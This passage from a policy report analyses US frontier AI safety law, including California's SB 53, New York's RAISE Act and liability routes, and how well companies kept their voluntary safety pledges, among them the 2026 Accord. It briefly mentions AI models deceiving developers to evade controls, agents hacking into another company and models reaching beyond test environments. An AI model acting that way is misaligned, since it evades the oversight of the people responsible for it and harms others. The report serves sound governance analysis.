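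Under California's law, a large developer writes its own safety plan. The state can then penalise the developer for failing to publish or follow the plan, or for misdescribing its own practices. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning in *Trust but Verify*. Companies design the safety practices because they have much of the technical expertise, and government bodies check their claims.

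A statute can also set a safety standard that companies must meet regardless of what their own plans say. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. A court could therefore have found a company's plan inadequate even if the company had followed it perfectly.

Suppose one developer promises that outside experts will test whether each of its models can help with biological weapons, and another promises to consult outside experts "where appropriate". Each then releases a model that no outsider has tested. Under California's law, the first has broken a legal duty and the second probably hasn't. Under a reasonable-care standard, a court would ask whether a careful developer would have had the model tested, and it might rule against both.

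The California approach therefore gives companies a reason to promise less. Customers and journalists can compare the published plans, which encourages companies to promise more, but a company's lawyers will probably worry more about the penalty.

### California's SB 53

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, covers anyone who trains or starts to train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning (GovBuddy's *SB 53* reproduces the text). Order 14110 used the same threshold. Frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year count as "large" and have extra duties.

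| Duty | Who owes it | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large developers | Review every year; publish material changes within 30 days |
| Publish a transparency report on a new model | All frontier developers | By the time of release |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets |
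| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | Always |
| Protect whistleblowers | All frontier developers | Always |

The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the risk that a model used inside the company will evade oversight. The Act does not set the thresholds or specify how good the safeguards must be.

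The framework also covers only catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Harmful chatbot conversations with teenagers fall outside this definition, so SB 53 does not make a company's promise to protect teenagers from them enforceable.

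A company can change its framework whenever it likes, as long as it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It could drop a promised test on 1 March, release the model on 5 March and publish the new framework on 31 March. The Act doesn't specify which version applies in between. The company would argue that it had followed its framework as amended on 1 March. But its transparency report would have to summarise the steps it had taken under the framework, and a summary implying that the old test still applied could break the ban on misleading statements.

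Smaller frontier developers can publish a brief transparency report that covers matters such as the model's intended uses and the restrictions on it. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. Companies may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

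### What companies must report, and who can check

Companies send incident reports to California's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Act recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to model weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury;
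- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

SB 53's list of reportable incidents leaves out some serious events. If someone steals a frontier model's weights and nobody is hurt, SB 53 doesn't require the company to report the theft, whereas a signatory of the EU's Code of Practice would have to report it within five days.

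The Office of Emergency Services must review the reports it receives from developers, but the Act gives it no right to test a model or inspect a company. The reports are exempt from public records requests. From 2027, the office must give the legislature and the governor an annual summary that does not identify the companies.

Employees could fill some of this gap. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who warns the authorities, or certain people within the company, of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or of a breach of the Act. An employee punished for such a warning can sue, and the court can order the company to pay their legal fees. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

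However, the law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. An engineer outside the safety team who reports a falsified risk report is still protected by an older California law, which covers reports of illegal conduct. That engineer has much less protection when warning of a grave danger that involves no illegal conduct, and many dangers may fall into this category because the statute sets no safety standard.

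### Penalties

*Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* (Public.Law) sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation and lets only the state's Attorney General sue for it. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in that much in about 26 minutes, and would take in the EU's maximum fine in about eleven days. The Act doesn't explain how to count violations, so a company that ignored its framework for five models might face one penalty or five.

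SB 53's penalty section applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under it. The Attorney General might instead use California's unfair competition law, which covers any unlawful business practice and allows court orders and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, according to the Attorney General's published list of penalties.

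That smaller figure could also produce a larger penalty against a big company, because California courts have sometimes counted each misled customer as a separate violation. At $2,500 each, 400 violations would reach $1 million. If a company misled 100,000 Californian customers about its safety testing, the theoretical maximum would be $250 million.

SB 53 can also give legal force to voluntary federal guidance. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as California's. A company can then choose to follow that document instead, but if it makes that choice and doesn't comply, it breaks California law, even if the guidance is optional under federal law.

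### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She complained in her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), that the original Act imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". It would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul signed the amendments, which brought the Act closer to California's law, on 27 March 2026.

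According to Davis Polk, New York's amended RAISE Act uses California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and requires large developers to publish their frameworks and adhere to them. It is stricter than California's law about reporting incidents. PolicyRisk gives the deadline as 72 hours after a developer determines, or reasonably believes, that an incident has occurred. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original level, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

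The largest difference between the New York and California laws is the regulator. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services with the power to make rules. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the main definitions in that state's law, and the legislature has to make them. New York's office may be able to specify what a framework must contain without waiting for a new statute, which would make it harder for companies to comply with vague promises. How much the office does will depend on its staff and on how far the courts let its rules go beyond the RAISE Act.

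### Early cases

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, the first major incident that might have tested SB 53. California officials decided that the breach did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In August, OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked the state to extend it to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

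In November California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the breach under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. No court has yet decided how closely a company must follow its own framework, or how to interpret an ambiguous one.

### When a broken pledge is deceptive

In states without such a law, a company's safety pledge may still be enforceable under older laws that aren't specific to AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, can act against deceptive business practices. It has to show that a claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and was material, meaning likely to affect their choices. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

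Breaking a promise is not always deceptive. If a company says "we will test every model" and changes its mind a year later, the statement may have been honest when made. The FTC's case would be much stronger if the company never intended to test, or if it kept the promise on its website after it had stopped testing. The case would also be stronger if customers saw the promise, because a letter to the White House that no customer read is harder to connect with anyone's decision to buy.

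The FTC has used this power on privacy policies for decades. Federal law didn't require most companies to have one, but the FTC treated breaking a published policy as deception. In 2012 it put Facebook under an order over its privacy promises, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. The case also shows a weakness in this power. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception and has to wait until the company breaks an order.

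The FTC's best-known AI cases concern exaggerated claims about products, such as DoNotPay's "robot lawyer" in 2024, rather than a frontier developer's safety pledges. The agency also reports to a president who prefers self-policing. In September 2026, Trump left the FTC out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of frontier models, as Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

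States have gone further with similar laws. The Florida Attorney General accuses OpenAI of misrepresentations about ChatGPT under the state's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices. According to Digital Policy Alert, the case began on 1 June 2026 and the state asked for a temporary injunction on 28 September. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* deals more directly with broken pledges, alleging that OpenAI gave misleading assurances about its safeguards and did not follow its own policies. If the courts accept that argument, companies could be liable for safety statements that no AI statute required them to make.

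A state can also get a company to put its promises in a binding agreement, as California did when it cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025. That agreement required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). But a state can get such an agreement only when the company needs something from the state.

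### Investors and injured people

Under securities law, people who buy shares or other investments can sue a company for fraud. They generally have to show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false statement that mattered to a reasonable investor, that they relied on it and that it caused their loss. Courts usually dismiss claims based on vague statements such as "we take safety seriously", but "outside experts test every model before release" is specific enough to be proved false.

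The rules are stricter when a company first sells shares to the public. Investors can sue over a material falsehood in the registration document without proving that the company knew it was false. According to Duball, Anthropic warned in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and said that more autonomous models could cause more harm. Such warnings help protect a company, but some courts have found them misleading when they described a problem as possible when it had already occurred.

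The Securities and Exchange Commission has penalised companies for exaggerating their use of AI, including two investment advisers in 2024, but those cases did not concern safety promises. Securities law would also be an odd way to enforce such promises. If a company skipped a promised test and its share price did not fall when this came out, investors would have no loss to recover, however dangerous the model was.

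Tort law lets people claim compensation for harm. In a negligence case, the claimant must show that the company owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused the injury as a result. If the company broke a safety promise, the promise can help show what the company thought was reasonable, but courts don't usually treat an internal policy as the legal standard. Some courts also hold a company liable if it undertakes to protect others, does so carelessly, and either increases the danger or leads people to rely on its protection.

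Causation is often the hardest part to prove. Suppose criminals use a model to shut down a hospital's computers, a patient dies, and the family learns that the developer skipped a promised test of the model's hacking abilities. The family would have to show that the test would probably have revealed the danger and that the developer would then have acted on it. The developer would also blame the criminals, although that defence is weaker if the developer could have foreseen the attack.

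OpenAI already faces lawsuits over delusions and suicides linked to ChatGPT (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). These claims concern injuries and do not require a broken promise. Neither does a public nuisance claim, which lets a government sue over unreasonable interference with rights the public shares, such as health or safety. A court can order the defendant to end the nuisance, so such a suit could change how a company tests its models before anyone is hurt. But judges have disagreed about how far nuisance law extends beyond its traditional uses, such as pollution and blocked roads.

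### Congress and the states

A federal statute could give every developer the same duties, but Congress has not agreed on one. On 29 September 2026, the day companies signed the Accord, senators blocked a bill to require safety reviews. Barmann reports that a comprehensive AI bill, supported by OpenAI and Anthropic, was still before Congress in November. According to Duball, Trump continued to oppose federal legislation, although his administration had sent Congress its own proposals in March. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had made an earlier House report on AI obsolete and that consensus was "elusive".

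Congress has also considered passing a statute to pre-empt, or override, state AI laws. Trump's order of December 2025 could not do this. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

The argument for a single national rule is much like the one for the EU's single regulator, since frontier developers sell one model everywhere. In his order, Trump warned of "50 discordant State" standards, as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Under separate rules, developers need separate lawyers and reports, and a large state can in effect set policy for people who cannot vote there. The federal government also has classified information about weapons and cyberattacks that a state emergency office usually lacks.

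These are good reasons for Congress to legislate, but the complaint that state laws conflict is weaker for frontier safety than for other AI rules. New York rewrote its law to resemble California's, and a company can meet both states' incident deadlines by reporting within 72 hours. Duball notes that most state legislation concerns narrower subjects, such as chatbots and automated decisions, where the rules may well differ more.

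If Congress removed the state laws before passing a federal one, a company's framework would become a political commitment again, at least in the United States, and the company could stop publishing it or reporting incidents to the state. Given Congress's record, this could last for years. Ziosi and colleagues add that California's experience can provide evidence for federal policy, and Congress would lose some of that evidence if it removed the state laws early.

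If Congress pre-empted any state law that "regulates AI", it might also block some consumer protection and tort claims. It could instead pre-empt only state duties that duplicate federal ones. Congress could also delay pre-emption until the federal duties had taken effect and an agency had the staff and powers to enforce them.

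## Company pledges to governments and how well they are kept

Without a federal statute, the US government relies mainly on promises from frontier developers. A voluntary pledge is a political commitment by a company to a government, usually made in public and in the same words as other companies' pledges. Three sets of pledges matter most: the commitments made to the White House starting in July 2023, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the Accord of September 2026.

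### Pledges, contracts and company policies

The Accord resembles a contract only a little, in that President Trump signed it alongside the executives. Each side of a contract gives something in return for the other's promise, and both expect a court to hold them to it. The companies make all the promises in the Accord and get none in return, and a judge would struggle to decide whether their controls were "robust" enough.

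A company writes its own policy and can change it alone. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), for example, describes how the company identifies highly capable models before they become dangerous, and Microsoft says it expects to revise the document significantly. A company shares the text of a pledge with a government and several rivals, so it can't edit the text alone and can only keep the pledge, break it or announce that it is leaving.

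Pledges and policies often work together. The Seoul signatories promised to write safety policies, and those policies contain nearly all the detail.

### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first commitments to President Biden's White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined in September, including Nvidia and IBM, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues, sets out the eight commitments:

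- to test models for dangerous abilities, using both staff and outsiders;
- to share information about risks with governments and other companies;
- to protect unreleased model weights from theft;
- to reward outsiders who report flaws;
- to help people recognise AI-generated sound and images;
- to publish reports on what models can do, where they fail and how they did in safety tests;
- to do research on risks to society;
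- to build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

The text gave no deadlines, named nobody to check compliance and set no penalty for breaches. Its scope was also unclear. The July version covered models more powerful than "the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. If "current" means July 2023, the commitments cover almost every leading model released since. If it means the day of each new release, a company whose new models never surpassed the best existing one would never have to test them. The September version instead compared each new model with the same company's best. That fixed this problem but left out any model weaker than its maker's best, however dangerous.

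The commitments companies made to the Biden administration stayed in place after Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. This is an advantage of a pledge over an order, but a small one if the new administration doesn't check whether companies are keeping their pledges.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Sixteen companies initially made the Seoul commitments, and the number later rose to twenty. They included Samsung and Naver from South Korea, Mistral AI from France, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu AI from China, so the pledge covered a group of developers that no single legislature could regulate. The governments at the summit issued a separate declaration.

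*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (reproduced by AGORA, 2024) asked more of companies than the White House had. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. In it, the company had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, explain how it would stay below them, and say what it would do if a model crossed one. In the extreme case, the company would not develop or release the model.

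Neither White House text contains a promise like that last one. But the Seoul text lets each company set its own thresholds and change its approach if it publishes its reasons. OpenAI used that kind of freedom in April 2025, when it said it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. A company has the most to lose by keeping a promise to hold back when a rival releases a model, as Downs and colleagues would have predicted from their work on treaties.

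The Seoul signatories also promised to be open with the public about how they carried out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit. They would share more with trusted bodies, such as their home governments, "as appropriate", but the text did not make anyone responsible for checking compliance.

### The Accord of September 2026

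Trump and six executives signed the Accord on 29 September 2026. The six were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The Accord has one page of commitments and one of signatures.

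The idea for the pledge came from one of the companies. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg started thinking about it at a White House state dinner the week before. *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) cites reports that he pitched it at the dinner, held for Chinese president Xi Jinping, and then drafted it.

Microsoft and Amazon attended the September meeting but did not sign the Accord. Their 2023 and Seoul commitments still apply, but neither company has promised the audits that the Accord describes. All six signatories had also made the Seoul commitments, and all except xAI had made the 2023 ones.

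Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the text, whose formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company promises four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls to monitor the abilities and alignment of its models (whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment, in areas "like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". The controls must also ensure that models do not hack into or access systems "in unintended ways".
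2. An internal team with the power to make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors to receive reports from all these people and ensure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

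*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) links the first promise's wording on hacking to recent incidents, disclosed by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, in which models reached beyond their test environments.

The Accord copies the private part of how banks control risk but leaves out the government supervisor, which can inspect a bank and order changes. Within a bank, the people who run a business watch its risks, internal auditors check their work, outside auditors examine the accounts and a board committee hears from all of them.

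Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but the phrase has no legal meaning, and a company owes no fine or compensation for breaking a moral obligation. He also compared the document to a constitution, The Straits Times reported. A constitution normally sets up institutions and gives them powers, whereas the Accord creates no body outside the companies. The White House set up a task force a few days later, but it has no power to enforce the Accord.

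A signatory that broke its pledges would therefore risk bad publicity and the president's displeasure. That displeasure could hurt the company, since the government buys AI and in June used export controls to force Anthropic to switch off two models. But the president could apply such pressure whether or not a company had kept its pledges, and could spare a friendly company that had broken all of them.

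### The deadlines announced in December

The Accord originally had no dates. On 3 December 2026 the White House published five after officials from the task force met the six companies, and Stan lists them:

| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team to keep watch on the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
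| Announce a dated roadmap for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to convene an independent board committee that will check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

These dates improve on the original text because they make clear when a company would be late. They are also voluntary, and some are less firm than they look. For example, the companies only "aim" to hold the board meeting. The roadmap is the only item a company must announce. It could meet the others without telling the public, so a journalist may have to take the company's word on whether it has hired an auditor.

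The deadlines are also in an odd order, because companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards for the audits are due. The deadlines allow an auditor to spend January helping to design a standard and February judging whether the company meets it, which would weaken the auditor's independence. They also allow the auditor to start work in February, after the standards exist.

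### What the Accord leaves undefined

The Accord's text does not set qualifications for external auditors, limit what else they may sell to the company or specify who may dismiss them. A company could therefore meet the deadline by signing a contract on 31 December with a three-person consultancy that has no other clients. The text also allows an "evaluator" instead of an auditor. An evaluator might only test a model's abilities, whereas an auditor would normally also examine the company's practices, including how it protects its weights, how staff use unreleased models and who decides whether to release a model.

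The auditor's access is also undefined. An auditor who can read only published documents could report that the controls work, but the same finding would be far stronger evidence from one who can read internal messages and test a model without its safeguards. There is no deadline for finishing an audit, and the companies don't promise to show the results to the government or the public, so a highly critical report might never leave the company.

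*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) identifies four choices a company has to make when setting up internal audit: what the auditors cover, whether they are employees or outsiders, how often they audit, and what sensitive information they may see. The Accord settles only the second, by asking for an internal team. The team's purpose has also shifted slightly. In September it was to check that the controls worked, but in December the White House described a team that monitors model safety. A company might meet the December wording with the safety researchers it already employs, although people who built the controls are poorly placed to audit them.

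The term "independent" is no clearer for the board committee. Stock exchanges have their own definitions for listed companies, based mostly on a director's job and financial ties. These definitions do not help much where one person controls the votes. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes, so he can in effect choose the directors who will oversee him.

The Accord's most important omission is that it doesn't say when a company must stop. Suppose an auditor finds, a week before a release, that the controls against hacking do not work. The committee must ensure that the company fixes them, but the Accord sets no deadline and does not require the company to delay the release, so it could release the model on schedule and fix the controls later. Under the Seoul commitments, the company would at least have to ask whether the risk had crossed its own threshold.

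The three texts compare as follows:

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | The Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 16 companies, in three rounds | 20 companies, from several continents | 6 US companies |
| Main promise | Test models, protect weights, publish reports | Publish a framework with risk thresholds, and hold back models that exceed them | Set up controls, an internal team, an outside audit and a board committee |
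| Deadline | None | February 2025, for the framework | None at first; now 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |
| Who checks | Nobody named | Nobody named; companies inform the public and, where appropriate, governments | An auditor that the company hires |
| What follows a breach | Criticism | Criticism | Criticism; possibly political pressure |

Of the three, only the Accord includes a promise of regular outside checks on whether a company's safety controls work, but it is the weakest on publication. The 2023 and Seoul signatories promised to publish some information about their safety work, which let outsiders test whether they kept their word.

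### Scoring the 2023 commitments

Wang and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to measure how well companies kept their pledges. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators taken word for word from the text, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Each of the 16 companies scored one point for every indicator that its public documents showed it had met, and zero for the rest. The researchers used only documents the companies had published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports.

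Two of the researchers scored every item separately, and the whole group then settled the disagreements. The two had agreed on 363 of the 480 items, or 75.6 percent. This is less impressive than it sounds, because two people guessing at random on yes-or-no scores would agree about half the time. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments. If two careful readers with the same documents disagree on a quarter of the items, a company can probably find a reading that suits it.

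The companies scored 53.3 percent on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3 percent (25 of the 30 indicators), followed by Anthropic (80.0), Google (76.7) and Microsoft (73.3). Amazon and Meta both scored 66.7 percent. Apple scored lowest, with 13.3 percent, though it had signed a year after most of the others.

The results varied even more between commitments. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another. The lower figure must be right, because the other five companies each met at most two of the three indicators, which adds up to no more than 10 of the 48 available points, or 20.8 percent.

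Rewards for outsiders who report flaws came next, averaging 34.4 percent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. All 16 companies reported on what their models could do, which also helps promote the models.

The highest average, 92.2 percent, was for marking AI-generated sound and images, but the researchers gave full marks to the many companies that made no models producing either. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 83.9 percent. This commitment accounts for four of the 30 indicators, so a company could match Apple's total score by not making those products.

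The researchers also gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did something counterproductive. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect. Stricter scoring would have lowered some results.

The first seven signatories averaged 69.0 percent, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 44.6 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier safety, averaged 74.4 percent, against 40.7 percent for everyone else. Wang and colleagues suggest that early signatories scored higher because the commitments fitted their existing business better, rather than because they took their promises more seriously. Companies that train frontier models already tested them and reported on them, while a company such as Salesforce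 mostly builds products for businesses. The scores therefore measure only how closely companies' conduct matched the pledge. Estimating how much of that conduct the pledge caused would require a comparison with what the same companies did before July 2023, or with similar companies that never signed.

### What companies did after Seoul

The main Seoul promise is easier to check because a framework is either public or not. By the end of 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published one, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Mistral AI, Samsung and Zhipu AI were among those that had not. xAI published only a draft in time for the summit in France. It promised a final version within three months but took about six.

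Sixty percent is a modest result, since the pledge only required companies to write a document. But only a handful of companies had such frameworks before Seoul, so several probably wrote one because of the deadline. This is better evidence that a pledge changed what companies did than anything in the 2023 scores.

In December 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where accidents can kill people. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A framework that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52 percent. Most companies had not said in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, or how capable a model would have to become before they paused development. The Seoul text called for thresholds, but vague ones met its terms, so a company with a low-scoring framework may still have kept its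 promise.

Other scorecards have similar results, though their methods differ. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index asks a panel of experts to grade companies on public evidence and their answers to a questionnaire. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest overall grade of the eight companies, a C+, and no company scored above a D on its plans for controlling AI more capable than people. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, whose method inspired Wang and colleagues, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of that fall may come from changes in the companies and questions covered, but the scores don't support the idea that companies become more open over time without being made to.

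### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 and called the release experimental. Within days anyone could use it for free, but Google had not published a safety report. Google published a short summary of the model's abilities and tests about three weeks after the release, and a fuller report at the end of April. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them and that outside testers, including AISI, had examined its models.

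The texts don't settle the dispute. In 2023 Google promised to publish reports on all new significant public releases of models within the commitments' scope. It could argue that an experimental version was not yet a full release, and it had said it would publish the documents when the model became generally available. The Seoul commitments require openness about safety work but set no deadline, so on a literal reading Google had a reasonable defence, at least under the Seoul text.

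The parliamentarians had the better argument about purpose, because a report published weeks after the public has started using a model can't help anyone decide whether the release was safe. If companies can also avoid the duty by calling a release experimental, they can postpone reports indefinitely. The dispute ended without a ruling because nobody had the authority to make one. California's law and the EU's Code of Practice now both tie a company's report to the release itself, though each has its own definitions of what counts.

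### What public disclosures can show

Nearly all of this evidence comes from documents that companies chose to publish. These documents are good evidence of whether a company kept a promise to publish something. If a company promised a safety framework by February 2025 and had none on its website in March, it broke the promise.

Scores based on public documents are much weaker evidence of what happens inside a company than of what it discloses. A developer that keeps its weights on isolated machines and watches its staff closely, but says nothing about it, will score lower than one that publishes strict access rules its engineers routinely ignore. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a zero may mean only that a company kept quiet, and that publishing everything about security could help thieves. They also point out that at least one company had published something on every indicator for weight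 security, so complete silence is rarely necessary.

A year after the first commitments, *MIT Technology Review* asked the companies about their progress, and six of the seven original signatories replied. Its article had more evidence of testing and watermarking than of information sharing or public reporting. Wang and colleagues found that their own results largely agreed with the article. But both methods depend on what companies say about themselves, so their agreement is only limited confirmation.

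Scorecards also change what companies do, though a company that wants a better grade may find it cheaper to publish a policy than to improve its security. Publishing still has some value, because a claim can later be proved false, and a false claim can lead to a lawsuit. But only someone with access to the company's systems and staff can find out whether the claim is true today. The Accord's external audits could therefore matter more than the rest of the document, if the companies give their auditors enough access and let the public see the results.

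### The case for pledges

The strongest argument for company pledges is that they can be made quickly. The Accord went from an idea at a dinner to a signed text in about a week, while the EU needed eight months just to postpone some of its rules. But carrying out the Accord takes longer. The companies, which signed in September, had until the end of December to hire auditors, and nobody knows when the first audit will finish.

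Pledges are also flexible. Wang and colleagues, who criticise the 2023 commitments, accept that voluntary measures let companies try different methods, think about more than their legal risk and follow one approach in several countries. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California quoted by Rugaber and colleagues, says the Accord tries to balance regulation with room for innovation, including innovation in safety. On the day of the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

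Trump offered a more practical reason. According to Duball, he told reporters that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex. Any regulator would face this problem. But the third layer of the Accord depends on outsiders being able to get into the models, and if an auditor hired by the company can do it, so could one hired by the government.

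Supporters also see pledges as a step towards law or a common standard. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the Accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. According to the Accord's text, it may make sense to turn the four layers into laws or regulations over time. Zuckerberg and Amodei both called the Accord "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, sounded more satisfied and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, as Basu reports.

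The evidence on whether pledges lead to binding rules is mixed. The frameworks that companies wrote after Seoul gave lawmakers a model, and California's statute and the EU's Code now require similar documents. Legislatures can more easily require what leading companies already do. At the US federal level, though, the 2023 signatories promised to follow their commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force, and more than three years later Congress has passed none. Pledges may make federal legislation less likely by letting politicians say they have dealt with the problem.

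Critics of the Accord mostly object to letting companies oversee themselves. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US communications regulator, argues that it leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight (Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*). Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubts that the public should put so much faith in self-policing after the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center says that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the risks.

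Pascal's point about the race is the hardest to answer. Even a sincere company may cut corners if it expects a rival to release first, and a pledge gives it little assurance that the rival will hold back too. The Accord could help if all the leading developers signed it and could check on one another. But Microsoft, Amazon and every Chinese developer have not signed it, and the signatories have not promised to show each other their audits.

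The critics' case that the pledge is worthless is weaker. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies already did, or had already promised, some of what the Accord contains, but some of it may be new for particular signatories. Meta, for example, refused to sign the EU's Code, which has provisions on independent evaluators, but has now promised an external audit in the US. If Meta hires a serious auditor, the Accord will have achieved something the Code did not.

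The companies could answer much of the criticism without waiting for Congress. Wang and colleagues recommend that pledges specify exactly what counts as keeping them, be tailored to the companies that make them and require a public progress report, for example after six months. A six-month report on the Accord would be due at the end of March 2027. In it, each company could name its auditor, publish the terms of the auditor's contract, list the problems the auditor found and say whether it has fixed them.

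## Government testing by agreement in the UK and the US

Under the Accord, each company hires its own auditor. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are public bodies that don't work for the companies, but they can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees, and either side can stop cooperating. The developer gets expert help finding flaws, and the government learns what a new model can do before criminals or hostile states can use it.

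### What AISI is

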